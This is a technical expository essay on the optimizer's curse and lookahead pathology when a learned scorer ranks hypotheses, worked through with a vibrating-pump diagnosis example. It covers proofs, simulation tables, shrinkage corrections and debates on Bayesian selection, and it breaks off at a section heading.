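# The optimizer's curse and lookahead pathology when a learned scorer guides search over hypotheses

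## Searching with a scorer that makes mistakes

The optimizer's curse is a result in decision analysis. If someone scores several options, with some error in every score, and picks the highest-scoring one, that option will on average turn out worse than its score indicated, even if no individual score is biased upward. Lookahead pathology is a result about game-playing programs that look some number of moves ahead, score the positions they reach with an imperfect formula, and work backwards to choose a move. In certain games, looking further ahead makes the chosen move worse, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

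For most of their history, these results concerned investments, oil tracts and board-game positions. But a program can also search through explanations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Scientist AI, a design in which one component proposes statements and a neural network estimates how probable they are. Whether the highest-scoring explanation is really as probable as the network estimates then becomes a practical question.

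### A pump that vibrates

Suppose a factory pump has started to vibrate, and a diagnostic program must return the best explanation from a list of candidates. The list might include a blocked filter, a worn bearing, a cracked impeller (the rotating part that drives the liquid) and thousands of others.

Bayes' rule gives the standard account of "best". Each explanation has a prior, its probability before anyone looks at this pump, which might come from service records. It also has a likelihood, the probability of seeing this vibration if the explanation were true. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results add up to one gives the posterior, the probability of the explanation once the data are in:

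$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(h)\,P(d \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(d \mid h')}$$

Here $h$ is one explanation, $d$ is the data, and the sum runs over all the explanations. With invented figures for a pump that can have only three faults, one at a time:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked filter | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Worn bearing | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
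| Cracked impeller | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Blocked filters are the commonest fault but seldom shake a pump, so the worn bearing comes out ahead.

For new scientific theories, where service records can't provide a prior, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses one that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. A short theory is therefore more probable than a long one that fits the data equally well.

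Working out the probabilities of three explanations takes a minute with a calculator. But a machine with forty parts, each sound or faulty, has $2^{40}$ combinations of faults, more than a trillion, and the denominator of Bayes' rule sums over all of them. A program that only compares two explanations can skip that sum, since it is the same for both. It still has to compute the likelihoods, which often require sums of their own. "The bearing is worn" doesn't specify how worn it is, how heavy the load was or whether the mounting bolts are loose, so the probability of vibration has to be averaged over all those possibilities. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with wet grass. The probability of wet grass given rain is easy to estimate, but working out the probability of rain given wet grass means considering snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other possible cause.

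Researchers often train a neural network, called an inference network, to output approximate posteriors directly. Training takes a lot of compute but happens only once, and each posterior then takes little compute to estimate. Some of these estimates will be wrong.

### Scores, errors, width and depth

An option, or candidate, is anything the search can pick, such as an explanation, a project, or a move. Each option $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$, which for an explanation is the exact posterior or its logarithm. The evaluator is any procedure that estimates $\mu_i$, and its estimate is the score $V_i$. The error is $V_i - \mu_i$.

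In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) take the true value to be what an analyst would compute with unlimited time, money and computing power. Their example, on a page reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), is a $50,000 consulting study used in place of a calculation that might cost millions. By this standard, because the evidence supported 0.46 for the worn bearing, a program that gives it 0.46 has made no error, even if the mechanic opens the pump and finds a cracked impeller, but a program that gives it 0.7 has an error of 0.24 whatever the mechanic finds.

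Evaluators rarely come with an estimate of their own reliability. *Minimaxing Theory and Practice* (Kaindl, 1988) criticizes game programs for reducing everything about a position to one number, with "no measure of its reliability". Here, reliability means the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality rather than from error, as defined in *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026). The same evaluator can therefore be reliable on one list of candidates and unreliable on another. An inaccurate scorer will still find the most probable explanation of the vibration if it is a hundred times as probable as the rest, but if fifty explanations are nearly tied, the scorer's errors determine the ranking.

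Search width is the number of options the program compares. Search depth is how many steps ahead, or how many refinements, it examines before it scores anything. For example, the program can score "worn bearing" directly, or it can go one level down, score "worn bearing because the grease line clogged" and "worn bearing because the shaft is misaligned", and use those scores to compute one for the general explanation. Computing a node's score from the scores beneath it is called backing up. If the refinements cover every possibility without overlapping, their exact posteriors add up to the posterior of the explanation they refine, but approximate scores may not add up this way.

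### Unbiased, calibrated, and accurate when chosen

People who call an evaluator "right on average" may mean any of three properties, and an evaluator can have one without the others.

An evaluator is unbiased for each option if, holding the true values fixed and scoring afresh many times, the scores of every option average out to its true value:

$$E[V_i \mid \mu_1, \dots, \mu_n] = \mu_i$$

Scoring afresh is easy to picture with consultants, since a different team would make different mistakes. But a trained network without built-in randomness gives the same input the same score every time, so "many times" has to mean many networks, trained from different random starting points or on different samples of data. In Arbuzov's terms, the errors of one such network are all persistent bias, with no noise that varies from one judgment to the next, so averaging its repeated scores would not reduce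 its errors.

Calibration turns the condition round. It fixes the score and looks at the options that received it:

$$E[\mu_i \mid V_i = s] = s$$

When the scores are probabilities, engineers can check them against outcomes. About 40 percent of the explanations that the program scores at 0.4 should be correct.

Unbiasedness and calibration are easy to confuse. Suppose two explanations both have an exact posterior of 0.5, and an evaluator scores each of them 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The evaluator is unbiased for both explanations but badly calibrated, because every explanation it scores 0.6 has a posterior of 0.5. A commenter on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* pointed to the passage where Smith and Winkler explain why this matters: when choosing, the decision maker knows the scores but not the true values. The decision maker therefore needs to know what true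 value to expect given a score, and unbiasedness only describes what score to expect given the true value.

Calibration is closer to what a chooser needs, but it is a weak guarantee. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a model which ignores the data and always returns the prior passes the usual joint calibration tests perfectly. A pump program like this would answer 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for every pump in the fleet. Those figures would be correct on average across the fleet, but the program would send the mechanic to the filter every time. The tests average over many possible observations, so an error on one can cancel an error on another. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that even exact Bayesian inference is calibrated only when averaged over the prior, not for each particular state of the world. For cases like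 the mechanic's, where there is only one pump to diagnose, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) developed a check in *Posterior SBC* that tests whether an inference method works given the data actually observed.

An evaluator is accurate when chosen if its scores are right, on average, for the options that win. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest score. The quantity that matters is

$$E[V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*}],$$

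the expected disappointment, and it should be zero. Calibration across all options does not secure this. Suppose that half of the explanations scored 0.4 are the top candidate for their pump, and that 30 percent of those are correct. The other half lose to some rival with a higher score, and 50 percent of those are correct. Taken together, 40 percent are correct, so a score of 0.4 is calibrated. But the program never acts on the losers. Whenever it announces a winner at 0.4, the right figure is 0.3.

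*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) ranks three checks of this kind from weakest to strongest. Confidence calibration tests only the class with the largest probability, classwise calibration tests each class against all the others, and multi-class calibration tests all the classes jointly. The ranking is a sensible guide to difficulty, but the pump program with the overrated winners can pass a classwise test and would fail a confidence test. Multi-class calibration, where the probabilities are right given the whole set of them, does guarantee that the winner's probability is accurate on average.

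Even a scorer that passes a confidence test can be miscalibrated for particular diagnoses. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) gives the example of a patient who hears that she has disease D with confidence 0.6. She wants to know how often people with that diagnosis at that confidence have D. A confidence test measures how often people who get *any* diagnosis at 0.6 have the disease named. A pump program could likewise be overconfident about cracked impellers and underconfident about worn bearings, and still pass the test.

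This confusion affects published work. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two relied on a predictive model to estimate what the chosen decisions would achieve. One justification was that the model was accurate, stable and well calibrated. They then simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one, and the standard methods still reported employment gains of around 60 percent. The simulation can't show how much of a particular published gain is illusory, but it does show that a model can perform well on held-out data and still be very wrong about the decisions an optimizer selects, because those decisions are not a typical sample of the data.

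Being accurate about the winner is also different from picking the right winner. If an evaluator adds the same amount to every score, the choice does not change at all and only the forecast suffers. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate and does not mean that the optimizer is deciding badly. *Valuing Winners* (2026) keeps the two apart by defining regret as the value lost by not picking the option that is truly best. With $\mu_{\max}$ for the true value of that option,

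$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{\max} = (V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*}) - (\mu_{\max} - \mu_{i^*}).$$

The winner's score can therefore equal the true value of the best available option even when the program has chosen a poor one, because the overestimate can exactly offset the loss.

### Where the two results come from

The optimizer's curse concerns the width of a search. It needs only one round of comparison, and it first distorts the estimate. Lookahead pathology depends on the search's depth, because errors travel up the tree as the program backs up scores level by level, and it harms the decision itself. The two problems overlap in trees where someone makes a choice at many nodes. Gelman recalls a 2007 paper he wrote with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu about a decision tree in which the chooser takes the better-looking of two options at each of several branches. Averaging the winning estimates then overstates the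 value of the whole tree.

The game result was surprising because deeper search had always made chess programs stronger. Dana Nau found the exception in his 1979 doctoral dissertation. His 1980 paper, *Pathology on Game Trees*, summarizes the finding that on infinitely many game trees, searching deeper makes the decision "more and more random" until the search reaches the end. Don Beal, working independently, published an analysis of a simple mathematical model of game search in 1980. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he found that backed-up scores were somewhat less trustworthy than the raw scores that went into them. The wiki and *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* credit Beal with the discovery, but Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, lists Beal among those who took up the subject after his own work. Nau named the effect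 "pathology", and both of his papers acknowledge that chess and checkers do not seem to suffer from it.

The other line of work began in 1971, when three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, wrote about auctions for oil drilling rights, in which several companies estimate the value of the same tract and the highest bid wins. They argued that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize", in a passage that *On Competitive Bidding* quotes and then supports with a formal model. A company's estimates could be correct on average over all the tracts it bid on and still be too high for the ones it won. Economists call this the winner's curse. Selection works the same way when an executive chooses among many projects estimated by one analyst, instead of many bidders estimating one item. Harrison and March studied the executive's case in a 1984 paper on postdecision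 surprise, the gap between the actual result of a decision and the estimated one. Smith and Winkler named the effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. They thought their own profession had neither understood nor appreciated it, and they suspected that it helps explain why executives distrust the analyses they pay for.

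## Why the top-scored option tends to be overestimated

Even if the diagnostic program's scores are unbiased for every explanation of the pump's vibration, the winning score is too high on average, because the scores also determine which explanation wins. Over all the occasions when "worn bearing" might be scored, the errors average out to zero. But the program is more likely to choose "worn bearing" when the error raises its score, so the average error over those occasions is positive. A commenter on Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* was puzzled by this for a long time, since it seemed to break the rule that conditional averages must average back to the overall one. The apparent contradiction disappears when the chosen option is itself treated as random.

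### The proof

Hold the true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$ fixed. Let $m$ be the option that is truly best, and $i^*$ the option with the highest score. The program can see which option is $i^*$, but not which is $m$. Whatever the errors turn out to be, $V_{i^*} \ge V_m$, because $i^*$ has the highest score, and $\mu_{i^*} \le \mu_m$, because $m$ has the highest true value. Therefore

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_m - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_m - \mu_m .$$

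So the winner's error is at least as large as the error on the truly best option, every single time. Now average over the errors. The identity of $m$ depends only on the true values and not on the scores, so unbiasedness applies to it:

$$E[V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \mid \mu_1, \dots, \mu_n] \;\ge\; E[V_m - \mu_m \mid \mu_1, \dots, \mu_n] = 0 .$$

This proves the theorem, and both Ben-Haim and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) prove it the same way. The proof doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve, to be independent, or to be equally large for every option. The last step uses unbiasedness only for option $m$, so the inequality would still hold if an evaluator underrated all the inferior options.

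Averaging both sides of the inequality $V_{i^*} \ge V_m$ gives $E[V_{i^*}] \ge \mu_m$, so the winner's score is on average at least as high as the true value of the best option on the list. *Valuing Winners* derives this from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is never less than the maximum of the averages. For example, the roll of one die averages 3.5, but the higher of two rolls averages about 4.5.

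To see when expected disappointment is zero, subtract the right end of the chain from the left. The difference is

$$(V_{i^*} - V_m) + (\mu_m - \mu_{i^*}),$$

and since $V_m - \mu_m$ averages zero, expected disappointment is exactly the average of this sum. The first bracket is the margin by which the winner outscored the best option. The second is regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. Neither can be negative, so the average is zero only if both are always zero, which means that the truly best option gets the top score every time.

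*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* states that the program avoids overestimation only if it is certain to choose the best option, but that certainty isn't enough when options are tied. If three explanations are equally probable, the program can't choose a wrong one, yet it will still overestimate its choice unless all three get the same score every time.

Because the first bracket is never negative, expected disappointment is at least as large as expected regret. The average amount by which the winners fall short of their scores is therefore an upper bound on the average value lost in choosing them.

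### Three options

Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options each have a true value of zero, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest score is below the true value only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight, so it is too high the other seven times.

The average overestimate is easiest to work out for two options. The higher of two numbers equals their midpoint plus half the distance between them. For two standard normal errors, the midpoint averages zero and the distance averages $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 1.13, so the expected overestimate is half of that, 0.56. For three options it is $3/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or 0.85. Doubling the errors doubles the overestimate. If a program scores explanations by the natural logarithm of their posterior probability, an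 overestimate of 0.85 means overstating that probability by a factor of about 2.3.

Options are rarely tied exactly. In Smith and Winkler's next example, the true values are $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, with the same errors as before. The disappointment figures they published for this case in 2006 were wrong because of an error in their simulation model. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them, but the old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's 2019 notes.

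| Gap $\Delta$ | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 66% | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 83% | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |

At a gap of 1.0, where neighboring options differ by as much as a typical error, the disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. The overestimate shrinks as the gap widens, but much more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested.

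Smith and Winkler didn't say what the simulation had got wrong, but the 2006 figures match, to within about a hundredth, the amount by which the chosen option's score exceeds the true value of the *best* option. The simulation seems to have assumed that the chosen option was always the best one. Subtracting the 2006 column from the corrected one therefore gives the expected regret, shown in the last column of the table.

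Smith and Winkler called tied options "the worst possible case", which is true for disappointment but not for regret, because a program loses nothing by choosing any of them. Regret is highest when the gap between options is around 0.8, where the evaluator still makes frequent mistakes and the options differ enough for those mistakes to matter.

### More options

With more options there are more chances of a large favorable error. Suppose again that all the options are tied and that their errors are independent and standard normal. Expected disappointment is then the expected maximum of $n$ such errors, which *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives as an integral:

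$$m_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \varphi(x) \, dx .$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that an error falls below $x$. For a particular option to win with error $x$, its own error must be $x$ and the other $n-1$ errors must all be lower. The factor $n$ appears because any of the options could win.

| Number of options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
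|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 |

The figure for 1,000 options comes from the integral, and the others come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The error grows slowly with the number of options. Going from 10 to 100 adds almost a full standard deviation, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. These are still large errors on the logarithmic scale, since an error of 3.24 overstates a probability by a factor of about 26.

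The slow growth comes from the thin tails of the bell curve. For any positive number $t$, Jensen's inequality gives the first step below, and replacing the largest term by the sum of all the terms gives the second:

$$e^{t\,m_n} \le E\!\left[e^{t \max_i \varepsilon_i}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} E\!\left[e^{t \varepsilon_i}\right] = n\, e^{t^2/2},$$

where $\varepsilon_i = V_i - \mu_i$ is the error on option $i$. Taking logarithms, $m_n \le (\ln n)/t + t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln n}$, and so $m_n \le \sqrt{2 \ln n}$. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calls this bound "hopelessly inaccurate" for small numbers of options (it gives 2.15 for ten, where the exact answer is 1.54), but it has the right shape for large ones. The argument nowhere assumes that the errors are independent, so no pattern of correlation between normal errors can push the average above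 the bound.

The expected maximum error can be higher, though, if the errors have the same mean and standard deviation but a longer upper tail. For an exponential distribution shifted to average zero, it is 1.93 standard deviations for 10 options, 4.19 for 100 and 6.49 for 1,000. A program choosing among a thousand candidates could therefore overestimate its winner twice as much with one evaluator as with another whose errors have the same standard deviation. Measuring only the standard deviation would not reveal this difference.

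Selection also favors the options with the noisiest scores. Arbuzov gives the example of ten bidders for the same item, one of whom has a perfect estimate. That bidder wins only if the other nine all underestimate its value, which happens about once in five hundred auctions. A program choosing among ten equally good explanations would likewise almost never pick the one it had scored exactly right.

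### Errors that options share

So far the errors have been independent, but in practice they are often correlated because the scores share inputs. For example, every cost estimate for an oil field might use the same guess about how much oil is there. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options, each scored one unit too high or one unit too low with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75 percent of the time, so the top score is too high by $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ units on average. If the errors always have the same sign, both scores are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average overestimate is zero. If they always have opposite signs, the top score is always one unit too high. In general, the average overestimate is $(1-\rho)/2$ units, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors.

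If the options' scoring errors have a correlation of one, the winner's score is no longer too high on average. It is still off by a full unit every time, but it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

For many options with normal errors, one can split each error into a part common to all the options and a part of its own:

$$\varepsilon_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\, Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\eta_i\right),$$

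where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $Z$ and the $\eta_i$ are independent and standard normal. Since $Z$ raises or lowers every score equally, it can't affect which option wins. For tied options, expected disappointment is therefore $\sigma \sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_n$. With 100 options and $\sigma = 1$, it falls from 2.51 to 1.77 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.79 at a correlation of 0.9. Even strongly correlated errors leave a good deal of overestimation behind.

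This assumes that the shared part averages zero. If a network overrates every explanation by 0.5, the winner's score is too high by 0.5 plus whatever selection adds.

Normalizing scores into posterior probabilities, by contrast, increases expected disappointment. If a program rescales its scores to sum to one over a complete list of explanations, its errors must sum to zero, so an overestimate of one explanation is offset by underestimates of others. This makes the errors negatively correlated. With three tied explanations and roughly normal errors, expected disappointment rises from 0.85 standard deviations for independent errors to 1.04. With a hundred, the difference is negligible because each explanation's excess is spread over the other ninety-nine.

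Comparing models on the same test questions is a common case of partly shared errors. An easy set of questions raises every model's score without changing the ranking, but each model also happens to do well on some particular questions. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) analyzes this setting, in which the winner's apparent performance is still biased upward.

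Shared errors also explain how the bias can stay finite when the number of options is infinite. If the errors were independent and normal, the highest score among infinitely many options would have no limit. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) studies decisions such as how to divide money among assets, where every possible portfolio is an option. Two portfolios that differ by one percent of one asset have almost the same error, and the bias that the paper corrects is of order $1/N$ for $N$ observations.

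In one experiment with 40 assets and 100 observations, Iyengar and colleagues compare an optimizer that fits the data as closely as possible with more cautious versions that allow for the data being unrepresentative. The closest fit scores best on the data used for fitting, by definition, but a more cautious version did better on the true distribution. The in-sample scores overestimated some optimizers more than others, so choosing the one with the best score would have meant choosing the wrong one. They relate the optimizer's curse to overfitting in machine learning, where a model likewise looks better on its training data than on new data.

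Errors shared between judges have the opposite effect from errors shared between options. Averaging several judges' scores reduces only the errors they don't share, so a shared bias toward one option survives. Arbuzov works out an example with 20 equally good language models scored by other models. Each judge's error combines a lasting bias for or against each model, with standard deviation 0.5, and random noise with standard deviation 1. A single judge overstates the winner by 2.09 on a log-odds scale. Ten judges with uncorrelated biases reduce this to 0.66. If their biases have a correlation of 0.9, ten judges reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.89.

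### A good choice with an inflated score

The program can still reasonably choose the option with the highest score, even though that score tends to be too high. Suppose 100 options have true values that are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. Half the variance of the scores comes from differences in true value, so the reliability is 0.5.

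The scores have a variance of two and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 such scores averages $1.41 \times 2.51$, or about 3.55. To find what the winner is worth, one needs the average true value of an option with a given score. For normal variables with mean zero it is the score times the reliability:

$$E[\mu_i \mid V_i = s] = \lambda s, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

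where $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true values and the errors. Knowing that the option won doesn't change this, because the other options' scores carry no information about its true value. The winner is therefore worth about 1.77 on average, and its score is too high by another 1.77.

Half of the winning score is error, but an option worth 1.77 is still better than about 96 percent of the list. No other way of using these scores would do better on average than picking the highest, because the expected true value rises with the score. Shrinkage would halve every score here, which would correct the estimates without changing the ranking.

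The same calculation for other list lengths gives:

| Number of options | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

As the list gets longer, the program picks a better option, although it overestimates that option by more and falls further short of the best one available. In this model, the wider search more than doubled the value of the chosen option, but a manager who looked only at the growing overestimate might conclude that widening the search was a mistake. With other kinds of error, the chosen option's true value can fall as the search widens.

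Arbuzov derives an expected disappointment of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\lambda}\; m_n$ in this model. Expected regret is $\tau(1 - \sqrt{\lambda})\, m_n$. If the true values stay the same and the evaluator's reliability improves to 0.9, disappointment with 100 options drops to 0.26 and regret to 0.13. If reliability falls to 0.1, disappointment rises to 7.1, but regret rises only to 1.7. The score is then almost worthless as a forecast, yet the option it selects is still 0.79 above average.

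An evaluator can also have large regret and no disappointment. Suppose it scored all 100 options at zero, their average true value. On average, its score for the chosen option would be correct, but that option would be worth 2.51 less than the best one. Low disappointment is therefore evidence of good choices only if the upper limit on regret derived earlier applies. That limit requires the evaluator to be unbiased for the best option, which this evaluator underrates.

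The overestimate can lead to a bad decision when someone compares the winner with an option that has not gone through the same selection. *Valuing Winners* describes a firm that has a well-tested default and is considering replacing it with the best of several new versions. Suppose the default is worth 2.5 on the scale of the 100-option example. The best new version scores about 3.55, so the firm expects to gain 1.05 by switching, but on average it loses 0.73. The firm has ranked the new versions as well as its data allow, but it mistakenly compares the winner's inflated score with an accurate value for the default. The mechanic's program would make the same mistake if it compared the winning explanation's score with a fixed threshold for taking the pump apart.

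## Correcting the score before or after choosing

A firm or a program can get an unbiased score for its chosen option in two ways. It can correct every score before choosing, using what it knows about how good such options usually are. Or it can choose first and then rescore the winner with a second estimate whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

### Shrinking each score toward a prior

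Suppose the true values of some class of options follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the score of option $i$ has a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Bayes' rule then gives the average true value of an option with that score:

$$\hat\mu_i = m + \lambda_i\,(V_i - m), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}.$$

This is shrinkage, which moves every score toward the prior mean and moves noisier scores further. In the earlier example, all 100 scores were equally noisy, so shrinkage halved each one and left their order unchanged. Here some scores can be noisier than others, so shrinkage can change which option wins.

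Take a prior mean of 5 and a prior standard deviation of 2:

| Option | Score | Error (standard deviation) | Weight on the score | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4/(4+16) = 0.2 | 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.0 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 4/(4+1) = 0.8 | 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4 |

A has the higher score, but B is the better choice. A would need a score above 17 to be preferred. There is still about a 24 percent chance that A is truly better than B.

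If all the options have the same prior and the same size of error, they also have the same $m$ and $\lambda$. A higher score then always gives a higher corrected value, so the correction improves the forecast without changing the ranking.

### Why the corrected winner doesn't disappoint

Write $V$ for all the scores together, and let $\hat\mu_i = E[\mu_i \mid V]$ be the posterior mean of option $i$. The program picks the option $i^*$ with the highest posterior mean. Once the scores are in, there is nothing random left about which option that is, so

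$$E[\hat\mu_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \mid V] = \hat\mu_{i^*} - E[\mu_{i^*} \mid V] = 0 .$$

This holds for every possible set of scores, so it also holds on average, and expected disappointment is zero. The argument doesn't require normal distributions, independent errors or a short list. It also holds when $i^*$ isn't the option with the highest posterior mean, because any rule that chooses based on the scores gives the same result.

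Choosing by posterior mean also produces better choices. Let $j$ be the option with the highest raw score. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that

$$E[\mu_{i^*}] - E[\mu_j] = E[\hat\mu_{i^*} - \hat\mu_j] \ge 0,$$

since no option has a higher posterior mean than $i^*$.

The optimizer's curse comes back after correction if the prior or the error model is wrong. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the corrected values are themselves estimates, so picking the highest should bring the curse back. The proof that the correction works assumes that the expectation $E[\mu_i \mid V]$ the program computes as its corrected value equals the true expectation, so that the two cancel.

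In the earlier example of 100 options, the true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and the winner's raw score is 1.77 too high. If the program uses a standard deviation of 2 for the true values, it multiplies scores by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the winner's corrected score is still 1.06 too high. If it uses a standard deviation of 0.5, it multiplies scores by 0.2, and the winner's corrected score is 1.06 too low. The program chooses the same option in both cases because every option's error has the same standard deviation, so the correction doesn't change the ranking.

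*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also considers a very wide prior. As $\tau$ grows, the corrected values approach the raw scores, yet they stay free of the raw scores' bias. This is possible because, if the true values really are that spread out, the best option usually wins by a wide margin and the raw scores have hardly any bias either. With 100 options, errors with a standard deviation of one and true values with a standard deviation of 10, the raw winner's score is too high by only 0.25 on average. It is dangerous to use a wide prior merely because one doesn't know much about the true values.

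The proof implies that if a program scores each explanation by its exact posterior, the winner's score isn't inflated, however many explanations it compares. If the prior and likelihoods also match how faults really arise, the explanations it selects with a score of 0.46 are correct 46 percent of the time, even though each was the best of a long list. Selection can inflate the winner's score only by favoring errors, and an exact posterior has none. Any overestimate in an inference network's winner must therefore come from the gap between the network's score and the exact posterior. By the same reasoning, a full correction would require treating the network's outputs as noisy data and working out the expected posterior given those outputs.

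### Does a Bayesian need to allow for selection at all?

The shrinkage formula contains no term for the number of options. A Bayesian who looks only at the best of a thousand drugs corrects its score by the same amount as if it were the only one tested. Many statisticians find this hard to accept. The frequentists among them judge a method by its performance over repeated samples with the true value fixed, and selection clearly matters by that standard.

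In *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference* (1994), Philip Dawid defended the Bayesian position that a posterior already takes all the data into account, including whatever made the option stand out, so "the face-value approach is fully valid" (quoted in Rasines and Young, *Bayesian Selective Inference*, 2020). But with a vague prior, the Bayesian answer is nearly the same as the unadjusted frequentist one, which everybody agrees is wrong after selection. Dawid recognized this difficulty and blamed it on the prior.

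*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) checks the Bayesian claim by simulation. Each of 1,000 runs had ten drugs, whose true effects had a variance of 1 and whose errors had a variance of 4. In half the runs Senn recorded a drug picked at random, and in the other half the drug with the highest score. According to the formula, the average true effect should rise by 0.2 for each extra point of score. The simulated slope was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. Although the winners had higher scores, a given score predicted about the same average true effect in both groups.

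*Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) explains the paradox by pointing out that a fully specified prior contains far more information than it seems to. Knowing the distribution's mean, variance and normal shape is like having already measured thousands of drugs with enormous samples, so the results for nine more drugs add almost nothing.

In Senn's counterexample, a researcher measures *one* drug 200 times, splits the measurements at random into ten samples of 20, and reports only the highest sample mean. In this case a Bayesian must adjust the reported mean, since it will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average. The ten samples share one true value, so each of the nine hidden means carries information about the drug.

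Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, turned this contrast into a general rule. Rasines and Young illustrate it with a university that admits only students whose exam grades exceed a threshold. To estimate the ability of one admitted student, an analyst can use the ordinary posterior, because each student has an ability of their own and the threshold selects abilities and grades together. To estimate the average ability of everyone who sat the exam from the admitted students' grades, the analyst has to divide by the probability of selection:

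$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto \frac{p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta)}{P(\text{selected} \mid \theta)} .$$

The difference can be large. In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines plots a case with a standard normal prior, an error of standard deviation one, and a rule that only positive scores count. For a score of 0.1, the ordinary posterior mean is 0.05, while the posterior mean adjusted for the rule is about −0.58.

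By Yekutieli's rule, Dawid's conclusion applies to most hypothesis searches. Each explanation of the pump's vibration has its own true value, and a program that uses all the scores it has computed needs no extra adjustment. But a program that scored the same explanation ten times and kept the highest score would be in the same position as the researcher with ten samples.

Rasines and Young are less willing to rely on the ordinary posterior. In one of their examples the prior is standard normal, the error variance is 0.2, and again only positive scores count. If the true value is −0.5, a score passes the filter 13 percent of the time, and the 90 percent intervals around those scores contain the true value only about 57 percent of the time. Averaged over the prior, the intervals are still right 90 percent of the time, but Rasines and Young think most Bayesians would find such swings in coverage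 too extreme. They recommend the adjusted posterior in general, partly because it can be unclear which of Yekutieli's two cases applies. This policy is cautious, but if each option does have its own true value, the adjusted posterior underrates the option in the example with a score of 0.1 by more than half a standard deviation of the prior.

The two sides agree that selection makes the prior matter more. In a comment on Senn's 2013 essay, Dawid wrote that when people choose what to estimate after seeing the data, sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated". Rasines and Young explain that a vague prior is then a poor way to express ignorance, because giving the true value a huge variance amounts to a strong claim that it probably lies far out, where selection does little harm.

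### When the prior has to be estimated

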